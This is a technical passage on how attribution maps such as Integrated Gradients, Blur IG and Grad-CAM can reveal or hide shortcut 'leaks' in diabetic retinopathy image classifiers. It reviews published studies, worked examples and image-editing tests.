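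Suppose a network has learned to associate dark corners with disease. It gives the corner's brightness, measured from 0 for black to 1 for white, a weight of −4, so a darker corner raises the score. For a black corner, the attribution is (0 − 0) × −4 = 0 with a black baseline and (0 − 1) × −4 = +4 with a white one. The table also shows the attributions when the same weight applies to a dark spot, such as a haemorrhage, and to a white patch.

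| Baseline | Black corner (0) | Dark spot (0.2) | White patch (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −0.8 | −4 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | +2 | +1.2 | −2 |
| White (1) | +4 | +3.2 | 0 |

Every row uses the same network and photograph. With a black baseline, the black corner is identical in the baseline and the photograph, so it receives no attribution. Checking completeness doesn't reveal this omission, because the corner has the same effect on both scores, and that effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

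The dark spot's attribution even changes sign. The spot raises the score because it is darker than the surrounding retina, but it is slightly brighter than a black baseline, so measuring against black gives it a negative value. If the lesions in the photograph from Sundararajan and colleagues were haemorrhages, this could explain their negative centres even if the model gives no special weight to boundaries.

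A black-baseline map may therefore be blank exactly where a leak in the mask or border is. A notch in an EyePACS photograph gets zero throughout if it appears as a black gap in the disc, but it can get nonzero values if it appears as a bright tab. The oval outline of a stretched photograph can show up only in the pixels just inside the edge, so a thin line of high values there is worth testing even though the black area beside it is blank.

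A researcher can also check the score the network gives the baseline. If an all-black image gets a high score for grade 4, the network may have learned something about black areas. A low score doesn't rule this out, because the network might respond to black corners only when there is a retina between them.

Changing the baseline changes which pixels get zero attribution. A white baseline gives zero to overexposed areas, and a grey one gives zero to pixels of the same grey. Averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline would give the corner +2, but it would give zero to a mid-grey area, where the two values cancel. A random noise baseline has no single colour that always gets zero, but *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) shows that mixing noise into an image can create patterns that were not in the photograph. The network may respond to those patterns,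 which then appear in the map as features.

They propose Blur Integrated Gradients, or Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it step by step. If L_α is the photograph blurred by an amount α, the attribution is

BlurIG = ∫ (∂S/∂L_α) × (∂L_α/∂α) dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

The first factor is the gradient of the score at that level of blur, and the second is how fast the pixel changes as the blur changes. The path uses Gaussian blur, which removes detail without creating new light or dark spots, so changes in the score should come from features of the original photograph.

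If the fully blurred image has a brightness of 0.5 everywhere, the black corner in the example gets (0 − 0.5) × −4 = +2, so Blur IG can reveal it. But blurring doesn't remove a uniform colour cast, so the cast is present at both ends of the path. For a network that adds up weighted pixel values, the cast contributes nothing to the map, however much it raises the score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in Blur IG towards shape, whereas ordinary Integrated Gradients favours contrast with the baseline. When they used a greyscale copy of a baboon photograph as the baseline, Integrated Gradients highlighted the pink face.

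That example suggests choosing a baseline that lacks the suspected feature but otherwise resembles the photograph as closely as possible. For a colour cast, this could be the same photograph with its colours corrected, and for dark corners, the same photograph with the corners brightened. A search that starts without a suspected feature needs more than one baseline.

### Grad-CAM and the size of a lesion

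Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, needs no baseline. It works on the feature maps that a late layer of filters produces, usually the last one, instead of on the pixels. The program calculates the gradient of the chosen grade's logit y with respect to every number in feature map A^k, then averages these gradients over the map's Z positions:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

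The result is one weight per feature map. The program multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

M = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k)

Suppose there are two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.5. In one cell the first map has the value 4 and the second 0, so the weighted total is 2. In another cell the values are 1 and 3, so the total is −1, which the heatmap shows as 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because they want to show only the evidence for the chosen class.

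A blank area of a heatmap may therefore contain evidence against the grade. If a network has learned that a certain camera is used at a clinic with healthier patients, traces of that camera lower the grade 4 score and don't appear in the grade 4 heatmap. They could appear in the grade 0 heatmap, so it is worth making a heatmap for each grade.

The averaging can also make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong places. The 2015 competition network passes its 7-by-7 feature maps to layers that can treat each position differently. Such a network might use a lens-mark filter at only one position, where the gradient is 49, and ignore it at the other 48. Grad-CAM would average these gradients to 1 and apply that weight at every position, so it would highlight every mark the filter finds, including those that don't affect the grade. This does not happen in networks that average each feature map over all positions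 before calculating the grade, because the gradient is then the same at every position.

A more general limitation is resolution. If a network takes a 672 by 672 photograph and shrinks each side 32-fold, the last feature maps are 21 by 21, and each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024. Krause and colleagues estimate that a microaneurysm covers about seven pixels at 779 by 779, which corresponds to about five pixels at 672 by 672. One cell therefore covers around 200 times the area of a microaneurysm.

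Software enlarges the heatmap by interpolation to display it over the photograph. A pixel a quarter of the way from the centre of a cell with value 2 to the centre of a neighbouring cell with value 0 gets 1.5. This turns the blocks into smooth patches of colour, but the picture still contains only 441 separate measurements. If a microaneurysm and a speck of dust fall in the same cell, Grad-CAM cannot show which raised the score. The highlighted cell may not contain the cause at all, since each number in a late layer usually depends on a much larger area of the photograph than its own cell.

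Larger photographs help only a little. A network that shrinks images 32-fold would need photographs more than 9,000 pixels across for a microaneurysm to be as wide as one grid cell, well beyond the largest in EyePACS. Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps are much worse at distinguishing classes.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. The result shows fine detail within the highlighted regions, but later tests showed that this detail may have little to do with what the network learned.

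Coarse heatmaps can still be useful for finding larger features. A notch, a dark corner or a label printed on the photograph may fill one or more heatmap cells, and Grad-CAM can highlight such a feature even if it is black.

### Two maps of the same optic disc

Xu and colleagues compared three methods on a version of the retinopathy network from Gulshan and colleagues. One photograph showed hard exudates, haemorrhages and microaneurysms, and retina specialists had graded it as moderate DR. Overexposure had also left a bright spot on the optic disc, the pale area where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

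Grad-CAM's heatmap was too coarse to pick out the lesions. Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline highlighted the exudates at the left and top of the image, but also gave the overexposed spot a positive value. Blur IG highlighted the lesions but not the spot. Xu and colleagues call the highlight on the spot a misattribution and treat its absence as an advantage of Blur IG.

They have some grounds for this, since a noise baseline can create false features. In a second photograph, of an eye with proliferative disease, the same method highlighted many spots with no apparent clinical meaning. But a network can learn to use an overexposed disc if it is more common in photographs of sicker patients. In that case, the map with the highlight would be correct and Blur IG would have hidden a leak. It is impossible to tell which is true from the photograph and the two maps alone. Sundararajan and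 colleagues warned in 2017 that it is hard to separate errors made by the network from errors made by the attribution method.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes a faithful map as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. By that standard, a map should highlight the spot if it substantially influences the score, whether or not a doctor would use it.

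One can test this directly by giving the disc a normal brightness and seeing whether the score changes. The edit has to look realistic, because a black patch over the spot could change the score just because it is unlike anything in the training data. Edits of the same size elsewhere on the disc would show whether the location and brightness matter or any alteration has the same effect.

If the score stays the same, the network may still be using the spot. The exudates and haemorrhages may already have pushed the score close to its maximum, so that removing the spot makes no difference in this eye. Researchers would also need to add similar bright spots to photographs with few or no lesions. If the scores barely changed across many such photographs, that would be good evidence that the network doesn't use the spot.

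Xu and colleagues used this kind of evidence in another example. Blur IG attributed the classification of a carton as "eggnog" to its label, while the other methods highlighted the top of the carton. The researchers found that the network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's attribution independently of the maps. They report no comparable test for the optic disc, so their conclusion about the bright spot remains unproven.

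### Label leakage in explanations

A map can also make a grade look more certain than the network's own output. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call one form of this problem "label leakage" in *Don't be fooled*. Unlike an acquisition leak, it arises when someone makes the map, so it can occur even if the training data are flawless.

Suppose a photograph contains haemorrhages that add 2 to the logit for referable DR and a large healthy area that subtracts 2. The logit is then 0, so the network gives referable DR a probability of 50%. A map for "referable" ranks the haemorrhages highest, and masking everything else raises the logit to 2 and the probability to 88%. A map for "not referable" ranks the healthy area highest, and masking everything else gives "not referable" a probability of 88%.

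The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM all require the user to choose a grade, and the resulting map highlights evidence for that grade. If the user chooses the true grade, the map reveals information about the right answer, and a test of the map will overrate it. Choosing the network's predicted grade avoids this leak, but the map can still make the prediction look more certain than it is.

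Jethani and colleagues tested this on three kinds of medical data, including EyePACS photographs, which they trained a network to grade for DR. They ranked the parts of each photograph by attribution and gave only the highest-ranked parts to a second network, which they had trained on randomly masked photographs so that it would be used to missing areas. They then measured the probability this second network gave to the recorded grade. When the maps explained the recorded grade, many of the attribution methods led to better predictions from part of the photograph than from all of it.

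An imperfect second network could cause some of this excess. Jethani and colleagues estimated how much by testing methods that score features higher when they keep the probabilities of all the grades close to their original values. In theory, such methods cannot beat the full photograph on average. One did slightly on EyePACS, which indicates some estimation error. Across the three datasets, however, the excess was smaller than for the methods that explain a single class.

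They also compared ten attribution methods, using the predicted grade as the target for methods that need one. They scored each method by the average log-likelihood of the recorded grade across all the masked versions, where values closer to zero are better. Integrated Gradients scored −1.443 on EyePACS, close to the best result of −1.400. Grad-CAM came last with −1.988, possibly in part because of its coarse grid.

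An auditor looking for leaks should therefore avoid making maps only for each photograph's recorded grade. Those maps would show healthy-looking areas in healthy eyes and lesions in diseased ones, and could leave out a camera trace that lowers the recorded grade's score. Jethani and colleagues consider maps of a single class useful if the same class is used for every photograph. For example, maps of the grade 4 score for all the eyes in a dataset could show whether the same border feature raises that score in both healthy and diseased eyes. With a method that keeps negative values, the maps could also show which features lower it.

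### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They observed that some maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. An edge detector would outline the vessels and lesions in a fundus photograph, and a reader could easily mistake the result for evidence of sound medical reasoning.

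The first check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. A map that barely changes when the learned weights are gone cannot help find errors in that network. The second check shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains the relation between images and labels should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

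Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first check because their maps barely changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The fine detail that Guided Grad-CAM adds to a heatmap may therefore come mostly from edges in the photograph.

The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible with several blocks of layers randomised. The signs of the pixel values changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps of the trained and randomised networks fell to about zero almost at once. But someone looking at a map of absolute values, which shows only how strongly each pixel counts, could have mistaken the randomised network for the trained one.

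Sundararajan and Taly were replying to an earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They traced its results for Integrated Gradients to two choices. The first was taking absolute values, which removes the difference between evidence for and against a class. The second was including pixels that matched the baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black, so with a black baseline their attribution is zero for any network. These shared zeros are enough to produce a high correlation between maps from different networks.

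When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply to about 0.4. Most of the remaining correlation came from multiplying by each pixel's brightness, since multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42. With signed values, the correlation fell to zero. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy. The black surround of a fundus photograph would distort the comparison in the same way.

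Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can also cause a method to fail a sanity check. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they pasted two small photographs side by side and trained a network to classify only the one that belonged to a certain group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed. Vessels could cause the same problem in retinal photographs, since they have strong edges and appear in every image.

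A method can also do well on the randomization check simply because its maps are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise scores almost perfectly on a common version of the check, because two unrelated noise maps are very dissimilar and less similar maps score higher. Plain gradients are also noisy, which may help them pass. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured the change in the network's output, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

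Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a region, the upper layers cannot either, so a faithful map should leave that region blank before and after randomisation. They conclude that the randomisation check should not be used to rank methods. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation only as a complementary diagnostic.

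Integrated Gradients can pass the randomisation test on the image as a whole and still miss a leak in a black corner. Randomising a network changes its map across the retina, but with a black baseline, the values in a black corner are zero for every network, trained or random. An auditor who suspects the border should therefore compare the trained and randomised networks' maps there separately, using a baseline that differs from the photograph in that area.

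## What visualisations and maps have shown in trained retinopathy classifiers

Researchers have inspected trained retinopathy classifiers mostly to learn whether the networks use lesions, and the signs of possible leaks they found were largely incidental findings. Most of the networks respond to lesions, and most also respond to regions with no marked lesion.

### What single filters respond to

Kalmeijer inspected the 2015 competition network, whose author had published its weights. For up to 50 filters in each of the five pooling layers, Kalmeijer took the nine photographs that activated the filter most strongly, mapped the pixels responsible and judged by eye what they had in common. Some maps used gradients, and others used occlusion, which covers one small square of the photograph at a time and measures how much the filter's output changes. The two kinds of map gave similar results.

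| Pooling layer | Microaneurysms | Haemorrhages | Hard exudates | Optic disc or vessels | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 9 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 27 |
| Fourth | 17 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Fifth | 16 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 |

"Other" means that a filter responded to a mixture of things or to something unrelated to the disease, typically an image artefact. In the deepest layer, 31 of the 50 filters responded to a recognisable type of lesion. When Kalmeijer repeated the exercise on a network with random weights, even the deepest filters responded mainly to edges in overexposed photographs. This is good evidence that the original network had learned to detect lesions during training.

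It had also learned a filter in the fourth layer that specialised in spots of glare, and others that responded to artefacts. One filter in the random network responded to text, which suggests that some EyePACS photographs contain writing that a classifier could learn to use.

Finding a filter that responds to glare doesn't prove that glare affects the grade. The network may need to detect glare to avoid misclassifying it as an exudate, and Kalmeijer mapped what excites each filter, not how much the filter changes the grade. Switching the glare filter off and grading the photographs again would test this more directly.

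Maps of one photograph also can't show what this network takes from the patient's other eye, which could matter a great deal. The competition scored entries by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between grades and penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance agreement. Kalmeijer points out that giving each eye the grade of the patient's other eye would score 0.85, the same as the winning entry.

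Activation maximisation was less informative. Kalmeijer found the finished images difficult to interpret. Real photographs raised the filters' outputs to less than 10, while synthetic images raised them to as much as 10,000, so the synthetic images were very unlike anything the network would process in use. They were easier to interpret when Kalmeijer started from a real patch of retina that activated the filter and stopped the optimisation early. But a patch that starts with a microaneurysm and changes only a little will still contain one, so these images add little to what the real photographs show.

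### The order in which networks learn lesions

Some of the strongest evidence that classifiers use lesions comes from Quellec, Charrière and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Image Mining for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. They trained networks to detect referable DR in EyePACS photographs, without labels for lesion locations. They then compared the networks' gradient maps with lesions that four experts had outlined on the 89 photographs of DiaretDB1, a Finnish dataset.

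The researchers saved copies of each network during training, which let them follow what it learned. The maps first highlighted exudates and cotton-wool spots, when the AUC for referable DR was about 0.85. The AUC rose to about 0.93 when the network learned to detect haemorrhages, and then slowly to about 0.95 as it learned to detect microaneurysms. Three network designs learned to detect the lesions in this order. A shortcut would not obviously make the AUC rise as each new type of lesion appears in the maps.

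In the two better networks, the maps became worse at locating bright lesions once the network had learned to detect red ones. Quellec and colleagues explain that red lesions are usually enough to identify referable DR. A map may therefore fail to highlight an exudate because the network could classify the image without it.

The third network, AlexNet, detected referable DR with an AUC of 0.90, although its maps located almost none of the finest lesions, small red dots. It worked on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Quellec and colleagues scored the maps by the share of lesions they located, averaged over allowances of zero to ten false alarms per photograph. AlexNet scored about 0.03 for small red dots, but 0.62 for hard exudates and 0.78 for cotton-wool spots, so it may have relied on these other lesions rather than on a shortcut.

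Quellec and colleagues had to change the method in two ways to get good maps. They allowed only changes that alter a pixel's brightness but not its hue, and they added a training penalty that favours maps with few highlighted pixels. Together, the two changes raised the score for small red dots from 0.31 to 0.50 for net B, their best-studied network. The penalty barely changed the AUC on the validation photographs (0.948 without it, 0.947 with it).

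These changes are better suited to finding lesions than leaks. A map unaffected by changes of hue could miss a camera's colour cast, and a penalty on large highlighted areas discourages the network from using evidence spread over the whole photograph. Before training, the researchers subtracted the local background colour from each photograph and trimmed 5% from the edge of the retina, which probably removed many colour and border leaks. The results show that a network trained only on grades can learn to use lesions, but one trained on unprocessed photographs might also learn to use other features.

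### Vessels, the optic disc and everything else

Later researchers also described their work as visualising features, but they used maps of individual photographs instead of synthetic images. In *Feature Visualisation of Classification of Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, Pratt, Coenen and colleagues trained a network on 78,076 EyePACS photographs and reached a kappa of 0.81. They made gradient maps and class activation maps. Class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, weights the last feature maps by the network's final-layer weights.

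For grades 0 to 2, the class activation maps mostly followed the main vessels and avoided the macula, the centre of the retina. For grades 3 and 4, they moved towards the macula. Pratt and colleagues think this resembles what clinicians do, because early lesions tend to lie near the vessels. They may be right, but a network that used the vessels to estimate age could produce the same maps. Pratt and colleagues give examples and general impressions, without counts.

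The researchers also observed that the gradient maps of proliferative eyes rarely covered the optic disc. New vessels often grow there, so the network may be missing an important sign of grade 4. In one proliferative eye, scars from laser treatment stayed dark in the gradient map, and the researchers concluded that the network was right not to treat them as disease. But a gradient can vanish once a feature has had its full effect, so the scars could still have raised that eye's grade. Covering them and grading the photograph again would show whether they did.

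Reguant, Brunak and Saha (2021), in *Understanding inherent image features in CNN-based assessment of diabetic retinopathy*, measured the overlap. They trained four networks on EyePACS, made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the 89 DiaretDB1 photographs and turned each heatmap into a highlighted area with a sharp boundary. They then calculated

IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

where IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 if the highlighted area and the outlined structure coincide and 0 if they don't touch. The average was about 0.12 for lesions and as high as 0.75 for areas without lesions. Reguant and colleagues conclude that areas without lesions are far more dominant in the networks' decisions.

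The numbers don't support that conclusion, because IoU tends to be higher for large structures. Suppose lesions cover 2% of the retina and a heatmap highlights 20% of it, including every lesion. The IoU for lesions is then only 2/20, or 0.10. To score 0.75 for the rest of the retina, a heatmap must cover at least three quarters of that area, so it singles out very little.

Their count of missed lesions is easier to interpret. The heatmaps of the ResNet50 network mostly missed fewer than 20% of the lesions in a photograph, while those of the Xception network missed about 60%. Yet Xception had the higher AUC, 0.98 against 0.95. It may have used something other than lesions, or it may have needed only a few of them, since a single haemorrhage is enough for grade 2. Its heatmaps may also have highlighted a smaller area. We can't tell which explanation is right from the heatmaps, but a network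 that performs this well while its heatmaps miss most lesions is worth testing further.

### Lesions highlighted, grades wrong

Biswas and colleagues compared maps with lesions in photographs from a clinic that had supplied no training data. They trained MobileNet on EyePACS and applied it to the 103 test photographs of IDRiD, the Indian dataset. For each photograph, they made a Grad-CAM heatmap and an Integrated Gradients map for the predicted grade, and recorded by eye which structures the maps highlighted. If a photograph had several lesions of one type, they counted that type as highlighted if a map highlighted any of them.

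| Grade | Images | Graded correctly | Lesion type | Lesion highlighted: Grad-CAM | Lesion highlighted: Integrated Gradients | Other areas highlighted: Grad-CAM | Other areas highlighted: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 22 | None | – | – | 34 | 32 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Microaneurysms | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 32 | 6 | Exudates | 21 | 23 | 11 | 30 |
| 3 | 19 | 16 | Haemorrhages | 11 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
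| 4 | 13 | 7 | Haemorrhages | 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

"Other areas" leaves out the optic disc and the macula, which Biswas and colleagues counted separately.

A reader could use this table to argue that the network relies on lesions or that it doesn't. The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted exudates in 21 of the 32 grade 2 photographs and haemorrhages in 12 of the 13 grade 4 photographs, so the network responds to lesions in eyes from a new clinic. But the Integrated Gradients maps highlighted areas with no lesion or landmark in 30 of the same 32 grade 2 photographs. The two findings are about equally strong, because a photograph needs only one such highlight to be included in either count.

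The network often misgraded photographs even when the heatmaps highlighted relevant lesions. The heatmaps highlighted exudates in 3 of the 6 grade 2 photographs that the network graded correctly and in 18 of the 26 that it got wrong. They highlighted new vessels, which are enough for grade 4, in 8 photographs, and the network misgraded half of them. Biswas and colleagues could not explain the errors, because lesions appeared to influence right and wrong predictions in the same way.

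The grade 1 photographs are the most puzzling. The heatmaps highlighted microaneurysms in four of the five, but the network misgraded all five. The heatmaps show evidence for the grade the network predicted, which here was wrong. If it predicted grade 2, it may have mistaken a microaneurysm for a small haemorrhage, as human graders sometimes do. If it predicted grade 0, a microaneurysm makes little sense as evidence, and something else in the same coarse heatmap cell may have caused the highlighting.

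Some apparent errors of this kind may be errors in the labels. For example, a network that highlights a haemorrhage in a photograph labelled grade 0 may be right. Biswas and colleagues also used 1,593 photographs from Retinal-Lesions, a dataset of mostly EyePACS photographs on which ophthalmologists outlined lesions. The dataset's revised grades differ from the original EyePACS grades for 640 of these photographs (40%).

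### A spot on the lens

Most of the IDRiD test photographs contain recurring spots, which Biswas and colleagues attribute to dust or smudges on the camera lens. They enlarged one spot near the bottom of an example photograph from each grade. The maps highlighted the area around it in every example except the grade 1 photograph, where the spot lay on a vessel and was hard to see. The highlighting was clearest with Integrated Gradients.

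The network can't have learned this apparent shortcut from the IDRiD labels, because it was trained on EyePACS and not on photographs taken through the Indian clinic's lens. The spot also appears at every grade, so it could not have predicted the grade even if the network had been trained on these photographs. At most, the maps suggest that the network is sensitive to an artefact, perhaps because the spot resembles a microaneurysm.

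The network's errors are consistent with this. It gave 12 of the 34 healthy IDRiD eyes too high a grade, compared with about 3% of healthy eyes in the EyePACS test set. Spots that look like lesions could cause such errors, but so could differences in colour, sharpness or lighting between the two sets of photographs.

It is also possible that the spot had no effect on the grades. Quellec and colleagues warned in 2016 that gradient maps can highlight lens dust that resembles a microaneurysm, because changing the dust's colour would make it look even more like one. They call this a "disguise artefact". Integrated Gradients is less prone to this problem, although a black baseline can distort its values for a dark spot.

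Quellec and colleagues also warn that maps can highlight harmless spots near real lesions. Networks shrink their feature maps from layer to layer, so neighbouring pixels share part of the path along which gradients travel back to the image. A lesion makes the gradients on this shared path large, which raises the values of the pixels beside it. In their examples, vessels near lesions appeared highlighted for this reason. They call these effects "drafting artefacts" and say that they affect all methods that pass values backwards through the network.

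Biswas and colleagues say the spots may have confused the network and contributed to its poor performance, but they report no test in which they removed the spots. Editing the spots out of all 103 photographs and comparing the grades would have given a much clearer answer. The edit would have been fairly easy because the spots were in a fixed position.

### How many overlaps chance would produce

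Judging maps by eye is slow, so Biswas and colleagues also automated the comparison. They trained separate networks to outline lesions, then kept the highest 10% of pixels in each Grad-CAM heatmap and the highest 3% in each Integrated Gradients map. If even one of these pixels fell inside an outlined lesion, they counted that lesion type as highlighted.

This rule is far too generous. Suppose a photograph contains ten small lesions scattered independently of the heatmap. Each has a 90% chance of falling outside the hottest tenth, so the chance that at least one falls inside is

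1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

A heatmap unrelated to the lesions would therefore score a hit in 65% of such photographs, and in 88% of photographs with 20 lesions. Real lesions often cluster, which makes the hits less independent and lowers these figures, but they also cover an area rather than a single point, which raises them.

Maps can still hit lesions by chance under the stricter 3% threshold for Integrated Gradients. With ten point-sized lesions, this would happen 26% of the time. The chance can be much higher for larger lesions, because these maps are often speckled. If the top 3% of pixels are scattered at random, a single 50-pixel exudate has a 78% chance of containing at least one of them.

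In 20 of the 22 healthy (grade 0) photographs that the network graded correctly, the automatic method reported that Grad-CAM had highlighted exudates. By definition these eyes should have none, and Biswas and colleagues had counted none when they checked visually. They mainly blame the outlining networks, which often marked healthy tissue as lesions. The overlap rule then counted many of these false outlines as hits.

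Using lesion outlines drawn by people avoids false lesions, but a heatmap can still overlap a real lesion by chance. In one part of the Retinal-Lesions dataset, the heatmaps overlapped a haemorrhage in 235 of 320 correctly graded grade 2 photographs (73%) and in 112 of 241 misgraded ones (46%). Eyes with more haemorrhages are probably easier to grade, and a heatmap is more likely to overlap a haemorrhage in them by chance. The difference would therefore be likely even if the heatmaps were meaningless, though it could also mean that the network does better when it uses haemorrhages.

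A better measure is the share of all lesion pixels that fall inside the highlighted area, because it does not automatically rise with the number of lesions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models*, calculated this share for 16 networks, again defining the highlighted area as the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. They averaged the results over five attribution methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, and over five photographs per grade.

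A random map would include about 10% of the lesion pixels, or about 13% if it highlighted only the retina, because a circular retina that just fits inside a square image covers 79% of it. The best network for grade 1, VGG19, reached 51%. VGG16 reached 37% for grade 3 and 28% for grade 4. DenseNet networks reached only about 15% to 18% for grade 3, and EfficientNet-B3 reached 14% for grade 4, barely more than chance.

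VGG19's 51% is well above chance, but lesions were a tiny part of what its maps highlighted. Zhang and colleagues also report a Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) of 0.025 for VGG19 at grade 1. Together, the 51% and the Dice coefficient imply that lesions covered roughly 0.25% of the photograph and that only about 1% of the highlighted pixels lay inside them. This low figure doesn't show that the network ignored lesions, because the highlighted area was fixed at 10% of the photograph, and even a map that covered every lesion would have had only about 2.5% of its highlighted pixels inside them.

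Position may also account for some of the overlap. If microaneurysms tend to lie near vessels, a map that highlights vessels will cover more of them than a random map would, even if the network doesn't respond to microaneurysms. One way to check is to compare each map with the lesions outlined in another patient's photograph, after aligning the two eyes. Any overlap with those lesions must come from where lesions and highlights usually lie.

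Zhang and colleagues tested the response to lesions more directly by copying microaneurysms from diseased eyes into a healthy photograph, with between 6 and 14 in each version. They did the same with 5 to 13 haemorrhages in another photograph. The highlighted regions shifted as the number of lesions changed, in VGG16 and in other networks. This supports the view that the networks respond to lesions, though the researchers would need to paste in dust spots of the same size to show that the networks don't respond to just any dark dot. The heatmaps came from ScoreCAM, which the researchers left out of their numerical comparison because its results were unstable.

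Their 25 photographs were also unlikely to reveal a leak, because the researchers chose images that were representative of each grade and had as little noise as possible. This favours clean pictures over those with dust, glare or odd borders.

### Different networks, different maps

Networks can agree on the grade but highlight different areas of the photograph. Reguant and colleagues found that the areas highlighted by their four networks could differ by as much as 70%, with the greatest overlap on lesions. This overlap is some evidence that the networks use lesions, because four designs trained on the same photographs are more likely to share a real sign of disease than a quirk of one network. However, all four could also learn a leak that predicts the grade throughout the training data.

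Researchers in Australia trained 27 networks to detect referable DR and combined each network's Grad-CAM heatmaps over 757 photographs. Eleven networks' heatmaps mainly highlighted the centre of the macula, the side nearest the temple or both. Ten highlighted broad areas of the retina, and three had no pattern the researchers could interpret. The other three highlighted the boundary of the photograph. A border leak would produce this pattern, so those three networks would be the first to test with the border covered or altered. Across all 27 networks, the heatmaps overlapped most with exudates (Dice coefficient 0.39) and much less with venous beading or new vessels at the optic disc (both 0.11).

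Some of the variation may come from the attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues found that the simple VGG networks gave the most concentrated maps and the compact EfficientNet networks the least, which they attribute to the networks' structure. A map may be scattered because the network uses scattered evidence or because gradients pass through its layers less cleanly. Masking the highlighted pixels helps distinguish these explanations. For grade 2 photographs, hiding the pixels ranked highest in EfficientNet-B1's maps in stages lowered the network's confidence by an average of only 0.09. The maps had probably failed to identify what the network was using, so they could not show whether it used a leak.

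### What maps do to the people who read them

Heatmaps can also change a grader's decision. Biswas and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sayres and colleagues, who showed graders a network's predictions and green Integrated Gradients heatmaps laid over the photographs. Seeing both made graders more accurate for patients with DR and less accurate for patients without it.

One plausible reason is that even a map of a healthy eye has a brightest region. A grader who expects the green patches to mark disease may find a lesion in a harmless spot. Someone checking a classifier for leaks could make the opposite mistake, noticing a few highlighted haemorrhages and ignoring the border. Showing readers maps from healthy and diseased eyes without their grades, mixed with some from a network with random weights, would indicate roughly how much of the interpretation comes from the reader.

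## Changing the image to test whether a suspected feature matters

A highlighted region on an attribution map can give researchers reason to suspect a feature, which they can then test by editing the photograph. They change only that feature, run the photograph through the network again and record how much the score changes. Both versions show the same eye, so the lesions, the patient's age and the clinic stay the same. If the network ignores notches, painting over one should leave the grade unchanged, even if notches and severe disease come from the same clinics.

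Painting over any part of a photograph can change the score, so the test needs a control. Suppose a photograph's logit for referable DR is 1.2, and that it falls to 0.5 when the researcher paints over the notch but only to 1.0 when the researcher paints over an equally large piece of border without a notch. Painting alone lowers the logit by 0.2, so the notch accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.7 fall.

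### Covering part of the image

The simplest edit is to cover a whole region of the image. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) did this with chest X-rays and with fundus photographs labelled for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose glaucoma mainly from the optic disc, so a network that still detects it with the disc covered is probably using something else. The study did not include DR, but the same method can be used there.

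Researchers made five versions of the 1,345 photographs in the Chákṣu dataset. One was the full photograph, two covered either the optic disc or a rectangle around it, and two kept only the disc or only the rectangle. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all five. Training on photographs with the disc covered shows whether the rest of the image contains information about the label. Taking a network trained on full photographs and testing it on the covered ones shows whether that network uses this information.

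With the rectangle covered in both training and testing, the AUC for glaucoma was 0.44, no better than guessing, compared with 0.68 for full photographs and 0.78 for the disc alone. By contrast, a network trained on full chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs still had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers covered the lungs. Some of that fluid can lie outside the lungs' outline, but networks trained and tested with a whole rectangle covered still reached at least 0.85. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in X-rays without the lungs.

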